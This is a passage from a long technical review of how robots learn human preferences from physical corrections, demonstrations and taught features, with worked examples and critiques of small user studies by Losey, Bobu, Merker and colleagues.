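| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last difference was not significant, nor was the difference on a second question about whether the robot's responses were surprising. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode". An impedance-controlled arm responds the same way to every push, so its response is easy to anticipate even when it doesn't help. When the learning arm replans, its whole remaining path can change, and the person feels the new path only through the arm's spring-like resistance.

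The gap in understanding is less impressive than it looks, because the rating was based partly on a statement that the robot had learned from the participant's corrections, and an impedance-controlled robot cannot learn.

The study is also an easy test of reward inference. The robot had only two features per task, path length and the feature that needed correcting, and the weight on path length was fixed. The robot could only interpret a push as a reason to raise or lower the other weight, so the two update rules were identical. The measure of task cost covered only the feature that needed correcting, so it did not penalize participants who tilted the cup while moving it away from the laptop. The results show that a robot should learn from pushes, but they provide little evidence about whether it can tell which preference a push expresses.

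### One weight or all of them

Before testing the two rules on people, Losey and colleagues tested them on a simulated teacher whose goal was to have the robot carry a cup closer to the table. The teacher had no preference about the cup's distance from their body but tended to pull it toward themselves by accident. Over 100 runs, the teacher corrected the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. When the teacher made no errors, the two rules performed identically.

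Twelve people then taught the real arm under both rules. In one task, the arm carried the cup too high but already had the right weight for the cup's angle. In the other, both weights were wrong. The results depended on the task:

| Measure | One wrong weight | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of final and target weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Error in cup angle on the final planned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
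| Error in table distance on the final planned path | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |

The dot product is similar to the alignment score but isn't divided by the lengths of the vectors, so it can rise when the weights get larger, not only when their direction improves. The regret of the final planned path still supports the same conclusion, because it was lower with one-at-a-time updating when both weights were wrong, but not when only one was.

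The simulation matches the task with one wrong weight because in both, the robot started with the right weight on the feature that the teacher disturbed by accident. One-at-a-time updating clearly performed better in the simulation. With people, it protected the cup angle but left the table distance, the only feature they were trying to correct, significantly further from the target (p < 0.001). It also didn't reduce the time people spent pushing or the force they used.

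The clumsy push in the worked example may explain this. The simulated robot was a point moving in a plane, so it had no wrist to turn. On a seven-joint arm, a downward push can easily change the cup's angle more than its height, and the one-at-a-time rule then discards the change the person wanted. Losey and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave open which rule is better for simple corrections.

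The rule also had no main effect on the regret of the path that the arm actually followed. Participants could make up for a bad estimate by pushing the arm again. Better final weights would matter more if the arm then moved another cup without anyone pushing it, but the study did not test this.

Participants noticed some of the difference. They rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at updating what they had meant to change (p = 0.031) and reported less need to undo what it had learned by mistake (p < 0.01), but they did not feel more successful at teaching it.

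### What the design makes easy

In both studies, participants saw the desired path before they started. This was a sensible way to communicate a numerical target, but it also made participants behave more like the simulated teacher, which guides the robot back toward a known best path whenever it strays too far. Someone correcting a robot at home has no such path to copy. They may know only that the cup is too close to the laptop, and may push the cup much too far away or not far enough.

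In the second study, Losey and colleagues also told participants which features the robot knew and how the current rule worked, because figuring out the rules partway through would have blurred the comparison. They did not tell anyone to correct one feature at a time, but a person who knows that the robot will update only one weight has a good reason to try. The advantage of one-at-a-time updating may therefore come partly from participants adapting to it, and people who don't know the rule might benefit less.

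The participants were well suited to the task. All ten in the first study and eleven of the twelve in the second had technical backgrounds, although none had used this robot arm before. They also had to consider at most three features, and table height and cup angle are easy to see. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that practical tasks will involve more features, some of them unintuitive.

The article extends work that the same four researchers partly published at conferences in 2017 and 2018, so the three publications do not independently confirm one another. Later researchers have kept much of the design. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), for example, 12 participants corrected the robot in words while looking at its current path next to a goal path computed from the true reward.

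### Pushes that make sense only together

Both update rules treat every push as separate evidence, which causes trouble when a person can't fix everything at once. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, use the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag toward the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves that arm toward the right side but squeezes or stretches the bag, and a second push on the other arm restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone will infer that the person doesn't care about the bag.

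Their method scores the whole sequence. It adds up the reward of the path after each push, giving less weight to earlier ones, and subtracts the total effort. For each candidate set of weights, it then compares this score with the best score that *any* sequence of the same number of pushes could have achieved under those weights:

P(sequence | w) ≈ exp(score of the actual sequence − best possible score)

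Suppose the actual sequence scores 6 if the bag's shape matters and 8 if it doesn't. The robot compares each score with the best the person could have achieved. If the shape matters, the best possible score might be 6.5, because even an ideal teacher has to squeeze the bag a little. If it doesn't, the best might be 9.5, because the person could have pushed one arm straight to the goal and left the other alone. The likelihoods are then e^−0.5 (0.61) and e^−1.5 (0.22). If the robot started with equal probabilities for the two explanations, it now assigns about 73 percent to the one in which the shape matters, even though the sequence scores lower under that explanation.

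Finding the best sequence of pushes requires searching over the timing and force of each one. Li and colleagues do this search in advance for a limited set of candidate weights, so the robot can still update its estimate during the task.

Nine people corrected the two real arms, five times each. The researchers assigned one reward out of three candidates, explained its priorities, and demonstrated the desired path. They then checked how often each inference method identified the right candidate:

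| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82 percent |
| Each push independently | 31 percent |
| Only the final path | 53 percent |

Treating pushes independently was no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three candidate rewards. The probability the robot assigned to the right reward sometimes started high and then fell as more pushes came in, because each push damaged the bag's shape before a later one repaired it.

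Li and colleagues chose a task in which nobody can correct everything at once, the kind of task where their method should help most. They also ran a simpler test in which 15 people used arrow keys to steer simulated robots in a web browser. With one robot, people could fix nearly everything, so the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence of corrections. With two robots, it was much less informative. Picking one reward from three is far easier than estimating several weights on a continuous scale, so 82 percent is not comparable with an alignment score of 0.82.

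### Training the robot to expect clumsy pushes

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, change the update rule itself. In their analysis, a push is useful if it brings the robot's weights closer to the true ones, w\*. If g is the direction of the update and e = w\* − old w is the current error, that happens when

2(e · g) > α‖g‖²

The update must point toward the true weights without overshooting them by too much. In the worked example, the update from the clumsy push meets this condition under the all-at-once rule but not under the one-at-a-time rule.

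A robot can't run the test during a task because it doesn't know w\*. So Mehta and colleagues train a neural network beforehand on simulated people whose weights are known and whose pushes are noisy. The network learns to add a correction to the ordinary update so that as many simulated pushes as possible pass the test. The correction can be no larger than the original update, so it can't completely override the person's push. Training requires a model of people's errors and a *prior*, an assumption about which weights people are likely to have.

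In the user study, 12 people corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup across a table that held a plate and a pitcher. In the first two tasks, they taught it to bring the cup to the plate while keeping away from the pitcher. The three tasks had three or four features, slightly more than in the earlier experiments. StROL produced lower regret and less correction time than both one-at-a-time updating and a method that ignores pushes it can't explain (p < 0.05). With the other two methods, some participants gave up after a few pushes, so a short correction time is evidence of fast learning only if regret is also low.

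The prior included the targets of the first two tasks, so the robot had already trained on the preferences that participants then tried to teach it. It had not trained on the third target, which was to stay away from every object and keep the cup upright. The significance tests pooled all three tasks, so they don't show how much of the advantage remained on the unfamiliar one. In a simulation of a similar arm task, training with the wrong prior eliminated the advantage. Researchers can easily supply a good prior when they choose the targets themselves, but it would be harder to supply one that covers a stranger's preferences.

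Losey is an author of the original experiments, the sequence study and StROL. The methods have become more capable since the original experiments, but much of the evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers testing their own methods in studies with about a dozen participants.

### Other ways to tell which feature a person means

A person who pushes an arm down could also just say "lower". In *QuickLAP* (2025), Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues have a language model estimate which features a remark is about and how much their weights should change. The robot combines this with the push, separately for each weight:

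change in wᵢ = (sᵢΔφᵢ + mᵢ) / (pᵢsᵢ + 1)

Here Δφᵢ is the change in the feature caused by the push, and mᵢ is the language model's suggested change in weight. A large sᵢ means the suggestion is uncertain, and a large pᵢ keeps the weight close to its old value, as it does for features the remark wasn't about.

In the clumsy push described earlier, closeness rose by 0.2 and uprightness fell by 0.3. If the person says "lower", the language model might return a suggested increase of 0.3 for the closeness weight, with s = 0.5 and p = 2. The weight then rises by (0.1 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.2. For uprightness, the model returns no suggested change, with s = 10 and p = 100, so the turn of the wrist lowers that weight by only 0.003.

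Twelve experts tried the method on a robot arm, using a hand controller, and 15 non-experts tried it in a driving simulator with a steering wheel. Both groups saw the desired behavior first. In the driving study, combining speech with corrections led to smaller errors in the weights than the all-at-once rule without speech (p = 0.040) or speech alone (p = 0.015). Participants found the combination more understandable and collaborative than the rule without speech, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. The study had no one-at-a-time condition, so it doesn't show whether using speech identifies the intended feature better than choosing the one that changed most.

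Abi Nader and colleagues also ran simulations to separate two possible benefits of language: knowing which features a person means and knowing how much to change their weights. In one driving scene, knowing only the features reduced the error from 0.59 to 0.30, and adding the suggested amounts reduced it to 0.08. In the arm simulation, the full method reduced the error to 0.044, but knowing only the features made almost no difference (0.102 against 0.100), so a robot may identify the right features and still learn too little from a push.

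In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose that people correct a robot by moving the objects around it instead of the robot itself. Pulling an arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, path length and distance from everything else on the table. If the person slides the laptop away and the robot's motion stays the same, the correction can only be about the laptop. In a test with a cup next to the laptop, none of their models identified the laptop as the object to avoid from corrections to the robot's motion, but one did after someone moved the laptop. The researchers supplied all the corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show whether other people would find moving objects natural.

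### When people decide to push

All these methods assume that people push when something is wrong. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people who each watched an arm place 64 colored shapes into matching holes. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 75 percent of trials for half the participants and in 25 percent for the other half.

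| Type of error | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8 percent | 11.3 percent |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8 percent | 2.0 percent |

The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and intervene as soon as something seems wrong, but give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

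Under Losey and colleagues' update rules, a missed correction only delays learning, because the weights change only when someone pushes the robot. An unnecessary correction is worse, since it can change weights that were already right. As a robot improves, more of the pushes it receives may be unnecessary. However, the robot in this experiment only appeared to learn. It followed preset paths whatever people did, so the study can't show how people's corrections would change as a robot improved.

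The timing of a push also carries information that the update rules don't use. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that timing helps a robot guess, early in a correction, where the person wants the arm to go. It helped little in learning the precise constraints on the goal, which the end of the correction already reveals.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 corrections from a dataset of 120 people into comparisons. They assumed that the robot's behavior was getting worse before a push, so they ranked each moment before the push above the next. They also ranked the corrected path above the rest of the original plan. The resulting scores worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Neural networks inferred the goal far better than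 weighted sums did. With the comparisons between corrected and planned paths, the average mismatch with the true goal was 0.07 for neural networks and 1.57 for weighted sums.

That result is a reason to doubt that a weighted sum is always adequate. But the task was to infer a location from features such as progress and directness of motion, so the result doesn't show that people's preferences about tilt or laptops have a more complicated form. The true goal also guided the training, and no robot has yet acted on the learned scores. The assumption that behavior gets steadily worse until someone intervenes may hold less well for incompetent robots, since people tolerate their mistakes for longer. The researchers who ran the 60-person study recommend giving less weight to what such a robot did before a correction and more to the correction itself.

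## Experiments where people care about something the robot cannot represent

In the experiments on physical corrections, researchers built each target from features the robot already had. At home, someone may push a robot's arm for a reason that none of the robot's features describes. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes the arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. Because the push also lowers the arm a little, the robot infers that the person wants it closer to the table and stays low for the rest of the task.

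The ordinary correction update makes this mistake every time. With α at 0.5, a push that raises closeness to the table by 0.2 raises the weight on closeness by 0.1, whatever the person meant. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem by itself. The probabilities a robot assigns to candidate sets of weights must add up to one, so the least bad candidate gains probability even if every candidate explains the push badly. Merker and colleagues study a different problem, in which the robot can measure the feature but the teacher neglected it.

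### Checking whether any known reward fits

Most methods fix the rationality coefficient β in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate β together with the weights. The estimate is high when some set of weights makes the person's behavior look nearly optimal, and low when the behavior looks poor under every set. A low β makes all paths almost equally likely, so the robot learns little about the weights from the behavior.

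The three coffee-cup paths from the start show how this works. The robot again considers laptop-first and person-first weights, but now with β of either 10 or 0.1. All four combinations are equally likely at first. The person takes either the path along their own side or the middle path, which they choose because it is the shortest. The robot has no feature for path length.

| Path the person shows | Laptop-first, β = 10 | Person-first, β = 10 | Laptop-first, β = 0.1 | Person-first, β = 0.1 |
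|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the person's side | 59 percent | Under 1 percent | 21 percent | 20 percent |
| Down the middle | 6 percent | 6 percent | 44 percent | 44 percent |

Neither set of weights ranks the middle path first, and a reliable teacher with either set would choose it only about 5 percent of the time. After seeing a demonstration of the middle path, the robot assigns 88 percent probability to the low β and remains uncertain about the weights. It could then ask for help, or ignore the demonstration and carry on. But a low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people make errors.

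For demonstrations, the robot can do this calculation afterwards. Bobu and colleagues used 19 sets of weights, nine values of β and 1,500 sample paths to stand in for the person's options. That takes too long while a hand is on the arm, so for pushes they look at wasted effort instead. If u is the person's push and u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, then

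estimated β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how heavily effort is penalized. Suppose k is 2, λ is 1, and someone pushes with a force of 10, mostly sideways, lowering the cup as far as a straight downward push of 2 would have. The estimate is 2 / [2(100 − 4)], or about 0.01. It is low because a person who only wanted the cup lower would be unlikely to push that hard sideways. If they had pushed almost straight down with a force of 2.2, the estimate would be about 1.2, more than a hundred times higher.

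The robot uses this estimate to compute c, the probability that one of its features explains the push. The update rule becomes

new w = old w + αc [φ(intended path) − φ(planned path)]

At c = 1 this is the ordinary update, and at c = 0 the weights don't change. At c = 0.1, the push that would have raised the table weight by 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Because c also depends on how well the new weights fit the corrected path, the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

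### Demonstrations in four situations

Bobu and colleagues tested the method for demonstrations with 12 people, who guided a seven-joint robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf, over a laptop, to a table. The robot always had the same three features: efficiency of motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers varied what they told people to care about and ran the inference after the demonstrations.

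When they asked people to avoid the laptop, which the robot could measure, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. All 12 together still pointed to the right weights, but with a β of about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration.

In one task, people were asked to keep the cup away from their own body, but the robot had no feature for this. As intended, its belief spread over all the candidate weights at the lowest values of β, and combining all 12 demonstrations made those low values even more likely.

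Changing the starting position was enough to make the robot infer the wrong goal. People again kept the cup away from their body, but from the new position some of their paths also stayed far from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence from one of these paths that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a shorter route without avoiding the laptop, and the robot's confidence was correctly low for the example from this group. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot favored the laptop explanation, though less confidently than when people were actually avoiding the laptop.

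This failure is worse than low confidence because nothing prompts the robot to stop or ask. It may do no harm until someone moves the laptop. More demonstrations help only if they distinguish between the two explanations, and a person who always starts from the same place may never give one that does. Bobu and colleagues expect richer reward models to make this failure harder to detect, since a model that can express more preferences is more likely to include a wrong preference that fits the person's input.

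The robot's estimate could also be uncertain when it did have the relevant feature. Asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The robot's feature measured something slightly different from what people meant by "close". It added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best path lowered the cup immediately and then moved it along just above the surface. By that standard, a natural movement was a poor demonstration, and a single demonstration did not clearly identify the weights, although all 12 together did.

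The researchers chose these situations as illustrations and did not compare the method with any alternative. The results show that both kinds of error happen with real people, but not how often they would happen in a kitchen.

### Pushes about a missing feature

Another 12 people pushed the arm as it carried a cup. The researchers told them to correct the cup's height above the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The robot did not learn from these pushes, so the researchers could later remove features from its model and calculate what the estimate of β would have been. The same push could therefore count as explained or unexplained, depending on which features the model kept.

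The estimates were significantly higher for explained pushes (p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes gave estimates near zero, but they still changed features the robot could represent, so a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned from them. Estimates for explained pushes varied widely because some people pushed more efficiently than others, so a clumsy push meant to correct the cup's height can look like a push about something else.

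Bobu and colleagues used these recordings to calibrate c for a live study with 12 participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Each participant tried both the ordinary rule and the cautious one. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the desired path first, so they all taught the same target.

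| Cautious rule compared with ordinary rule | Feature missing | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | Less (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Regret here means the difference in feature totals between the desired path and the path the arm followed, including any stretch where the participant was pushing it. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious rule (p = 0.0046). They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding how they wanted the task done (p = 0.46). For each rating, Bobu and colleagues report one overall comparison of the two rules, not separate ones for tasks with and without the feature.

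When the feature was missing, the cautious robot did better because it did not change its other weights, but it still did not learn what the person wanted. At c = 0, it learns no more from a push than an arm that only runs impedance control. If it carries ten more cups, the person may have to make the same correction each time. This may be why participants noticed fewer unwanted changes but did not feel better understood.

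Bobu and colleagues had predicted that the cautious rule would be no worse when the robot did have the feature, and they treat the lack of a significant difference as support. But a p-value of 0.9991 only means that the difference between the averages was tiny compared with the noise in the data. Suppose two robots get identical average ratings on a seven-point scale, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 0.8. The p-value is 1, yet either robot could be better by as much as 0.8 points. To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the confidence interval excludes it. That test would be worth running here, because a cautious robot can learn too little from a clumsy push even when it has the feature the person is correcting. For the same reason, the ratings of understanding don't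 show that people found the two robots equally good.

The calibration was also favorable because the recorded pushes included corrections of table height and cup angle, the same two problems that the live study used. The researchers also had to tune a setting for how much unexplained pushes vary, since they had no automatic way to set it. If it is far too high or far too low, c approaches 1 and the robot goes back to learning from everything. Bobu and colleagues' 2018 paper already reported the recorded pushes and the live study, so the 2020 article adds the demonstrations but no second test of the cautious rule.

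### Teaching the missing feature

A robot could ask the person to teach it what is missing instead of ignoring a push it can't explain. The robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) does this whenever the estimated β falls below a threshold. It asks for *feature traces*, movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, a person holds the robot's arm over the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

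A neural network learns from the traces to give every state s a feature value φ(s) between 0 and 1. The researchers train it on pairs of states from the same trace, counting the earlier one as having more of the feature:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp φ(s) / [exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)]

The formula allows for occasional mistakes in the person's hand movements. It also gets many pairs from a single trace, since 31 states give 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs. The researchers add ties between the starting points of different traces, and between their end points, to put all the traces on the same scale. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and returns to the push that it couldn't explain, which can now change that weight.

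Traces include states that good demonstrations would avoid, such as a cup directly above the laptop, so they show the robot what bad states look like. Creating these states with real objects can be awkward. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) let people move a virtual arm in a headset instead, and report results comparable to those with a physical arm.

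Because of the pandemic, Bobu and colleagues ran their user study in a simulator, where 12 people with technical backgrounds dragged a virtual arm with a cursor. Participants first practiced on one feature and saw what the network had learned from their traces. They then gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, distance from the laptop, and distance from a person, which counted more in front of the person than at their side. The researchers compared the learned features with their own formulas for these features at 10,000 arm positions.

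The participants' features had far smaller errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from features that the researchers taught in the same simulator (p = 0.0964). Bobu and colleagues rightly don't conclude from the second result that participants taught as well as experts. Outperforming an untrained network is also a weak test. Several participants, however, said they knew what they wanted to show but the interface made it difficult.

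To test whether these features were good enough for reward learning, the researchers added one at a time to the robot's existing features and set the weights using their own expert corrections. The resulting rewards were closer to the target than those of a neural network that learned from demonstrations without separate feature teaching (p < 0.0001), even though the network had the advantage of demonstrations from experts using a physical arm. The participants taught the robot only the features, not how much each one should count.

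*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder test, in which the robot starts with no features and people have to teach it all of them. Features taught by experts usually led to better rewards than the neural network did, but features taught by the 12 participants gave no reliable advantage. The researchers attribute this to noise in the traces and the difficulty of judging three-dimensional distances on a flat screen. They expect better results with a physical arm but had not tested that.

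The most important limitation is that the researchers told participants which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot arm away at home has to work out what bothered them and then find movements that isolate it, which is easy for distance from a laptop but much harder for a vague sense of discomfort. The participants' own corrections did not trigger the teaching either, so the study doesn't test whether the robot would have detected that it was missing a feature. The robot won't ask for teaching if a correlated feature it already has explains the push well enough.

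The researchers also chose the network's inputs using knowledge that a robot at home might not have. The network learned poorly from the arm's positions and orientations together, so they trained each feature on only one of the two. To choose which, they had to know roughly what the missing feature was.

### Finding features without naming them

People may find it easier to compare behaviors than to isolate a feature. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show people three paths and ask which two are most alike. A neural network then learns to represent similar paths with similar numbers, and the robot uses those numbers as features. In the user study, ten people each answered 100 of these questions and then 100 preference queries about an assigned scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen, which meant the robot should stay high above the table.

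With the learned features, the robot predicted held-out preferences better than with an untrained network (p = 0.0246). It also did better when the features came only from other people's answers (p = 0.0427), so a new user might not have to answer the similarity questions. However, the effect was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants changed their minds about which paths were alike when they rotated the view, and others struggled when two paths matched in height but not in distance from the laptop. The researchers had described both relevant features beforehand, and they concede that they had almost "engineered" how participants saw the task. Researchers have yet to test whether similarity questions can reveal a concern that nobody has mentioned.

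A language model could also propose the missing feature. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o compares a person's demonstration with the robot's best path, names a feature that might explain the difference and writes code to measure it. IRL then sets the feature weights, and the cycle repeats until the two paths are close enough. In simulations where a robot arm had to learn to avoid a laptop, the method reached a normalized reward of 0.90 for new destinations, compared with 0.63 when the language model wrote the entire reward.

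But the researchers judged whether paths were "close enough" by comparing them on the true features, including the one the robot was supposed to be missing. They left having a person judge this to future work. Newer language models would probably suggest better features, but those would still be guesses based on what people usually want.

### Editing the scene

FERRET, a scene-editing method by Ngui and colleagues, extends feature traces to the objects around the robot. People could move an object or change its properties, for instance by swapping a full cup for an empty one.

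The researchers tested a preference that depends on such a property: the robot should avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. They supplied ordinary traces with an open cup and "no preference" traces with a closed one. The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature in both cases. Two of the new networks had almost no error with the closed cup. But in other tests, these networks learned to avoid too wide an area around the laptop.

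FERRET still depends on a hand-written list of object properties, such as open, fragile and hot. If someone cares about a property that isn't on the list, the robot may again attribute their behavior to the wrong thing. The researchers made all the traces themselves, but they plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

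## Experiments with demonstrations that show only part of the target

A robot with the right features can still learn the wrong reward if the demonstrations leave something out. A person guiding a robot arm carrying coffee may focus on the cup and forget about the laptop, or they may know how the cup should move but be unable to make the arm do it. Someone who forgot the laptop can try again once the robot mentions it, but trying again won't help someone who can't keep the cup level, so the robot has to infer what they were trying to do.

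### Why indifference and inattention look alike

A model with a single rationality coefficient, even one fitted to a person's own behavior, treats that person as equally careful about everything. Merker and colleagues instead multiply each reward weight wᵢ by its own coefficient βᵢ, so only the product affects what the person does. Suppose three paths differ only in their distance from the laptop, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Someone who cares a lot about distance but pays little attention to it (w = 0.8, β = 1) takes the farthest path 47 percent of the time, as does someone who barely cares but acts on that slight preference very precisely (w = 0.08, β = 10). Even a thousand demonstrations would only improve the estimate of the product, without separating w from β.

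The layout of the task can also keep demonstrations from showing the whole target. If the laptop sits at the far edge of the table, no sensible path comes near it, so even a careful teacher's demonstrations contain almost no information about it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. Behavior alone doesn't determine which part of it comes from the person's reward and which from the way they plan, and favoring simple explanations doesn't rule out badly wrong ones. Watching someone in a differently arranged maze can reveal which squares they value, but no number of new mazes resolves this ambiguity, so the robot needs an assumption about the person that it can't get from observation.

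Preference queries have the same difficulty. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that when people split evenly between two options, the options may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. Even if the robot knows how attentive people are, the number of answers it needs to tell which option is better grows as 1/β² when attention (β) is low, so a third of the attention requires about nine times as many answers.

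Merker and colleagues assume that people will pay attention to a feature when the robot asks them to. Under this assumption, a request raises βᵢ without changing wᵢ, so the robot can use new demonstrations to tell which of the two was close to zero.

### Finding the feature to ask about

The Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying method assumes that people who attend to a feature keep it fairly constant. If someone cares about the laptop and is watching it, the cup should pass at a similar distance from it each time. The robot computes the variance of every feature across the demonstrations and treats a large variance as a sign that the person was not attending to that feature.

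What counts as a large variance depends on the feature, since a cup's angle and its distance from a person naturally vary by different amounts. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated demonstrators with every possible combination of attended and neglected features. They repeatedly drew ten demonstrations from each demonstrator and recorded each feature's variance. This gave two reference distributions per feature, one for demonstrators who attend to it and one for those who neglect it.

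The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features. For each set, it multiplies the likelihoods of the variances it observed. In this made-up example with two features, the cup's angle varied little and its distance from the laptop varied a lot:

| Neglected features | Likelihood of the angle variance | Likelihood of the laptop variance | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
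| None | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 12 percent |
| Cup angle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 percent |
| Laptop distance | 6 | 3 | 18 | 73 percent |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 percent |

The probabilities assume that all four sets were equally likely at first. The robot would ask about the laptop.

Low variance is weaker evidence of attention than it seems. If the cup always travels between the same two points, its distance from the laptop will hardly change, whether or not the person is thinking about that distance. If someone tips the cup the same way every time, its angle will also vary little, so the robot would infer that they had taught the angle well.

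High variance is ambiguous too, because people also let a feature vary when they don't care about it. People don't want a robot to ask about the apple, the fork and the marker in turn, so when a scene contains such distractions, the language model GPT-5.2 first classifies each feature by whether a typical person would consider it necessary for the task. The model is prompted to leave out a feature when the answer is unclear.

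This filter resolves part of the ambiguity before the robot asks anything, based on what a typical person would care about. If someone had an unusual concern about the apple, the robot would never ask about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all, which the person could answer in one sentence instead of giving several demonstrations.

### Giving old and new demonstrations different weights

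Once the robot has named the laptop, it collects a few new demonstrations. A person concentrating on the laptop may be less careful with the cup, so the robot shouldn't treat the new demonstrations as equally good evidence about every feature. It gives the laptop a low coefficient in the old demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. It then looks for the single set of reward weights that best explains both groups of demonstrations.

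If the robot starts with all its reward weights at zero, the first step of the fitting changes each weight in proportion to

nₒ βₒ (old average − path average) + nₙ βₙ (new average − path average)

The subscripts stand for old and new, n is the number of demonstrations, and the path average is the feature's average over all possible paths. Suppose there are ten old demonstrations and three new ones. The high coefficient is 1 and the low one is 0.1.

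| Feature | Old average − path average | New average − path average | Change with equal coefficients | Change with separate coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance | −0.05 | +0.30 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Uprightness | +0.30 | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The last two columns are divided by 13, the number of demonstrations. With equal coefficients, the ten old demonstrations cancel more than half of what the three new ones show about the laptop, and the new ones reduce the evidence for keeping the cup upright. Separate coefficients limit both effects.

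In simulation, the method needed fewer new demonstrations to recover the true reward than asking about randomly chosen features did. But the simulated person attended to whatever the robot named and ignored everything else, as the separate coefficients assume. Merker and colleagues also tuned the high and low values on simulated people. They call total neglect a conservative assumption, because a real person might keep the cup reasonably upright while concentrating on the laptop.

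### Testing the requests on people

Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm carrying a mug. Each of them taught it under three conditions, in an order that varied between participants:

- In the unguided condition, the robot only asked them to show it how to move the mug to the edge of the table.
- In the rollout condition, the arm first carried out the path it currently thought best, then asked for a demonstration.
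- In the explanation condition, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked them to focus on it.

The experimenter read the robot's lines aloud. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from people and distance from the laptop, for a total of 216. For every participant, condition and task, the researchers trained a reward on the new demonstrations and the same set of initial ones. Because training involves some randomness, they ran it 100 times and used the median result.

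| Condition | Change in normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 |
| Rollout | −0.016 |
| Explanation | +0.021 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than either other condition (p < 0.001). Each change is only about 2 percent of the available range but more than three standard errors from zero. Three extra demonstrations from a real person therefore made the reward slightly worse unless the robot had explained what information it needed.

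Participants were filling gaps in the fixed initial demonstrations, not repairing their own omissions, and the researchers had reminded everyone of all four goals before each condition. The right feature was also always given in the explanation, so the study doesn't test whether the robot can find a feature that a real person has neglected.

If the robot guessed that the person had neglected the cup's angle when they had actually neglected the laptop, it would keep relying on the old demonstrations about the laptop and largely ignore the new ones. It would also discount good evidence about the cup.

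The unguided condition also differed from ordinary teaching. The general instructions told participants to focus only on what the robot didn't understand, but in this condition the robot gave no hint of what that was. Someone who guessed wrong might have demonstrated one irrelevant goal very carefully and paid less attention to the others. People who simply showed the task as well as they could might have misled the robot less.

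### How much the explanation contributed

The three conditions differed in more than what the robot said. It used separate coefficients only for explained demonstrations and treated the others as ordinary ones. Merker and colleagues also report what happened when they treated all the new demonstrations alike:

| Treatment of the new demonstrations | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
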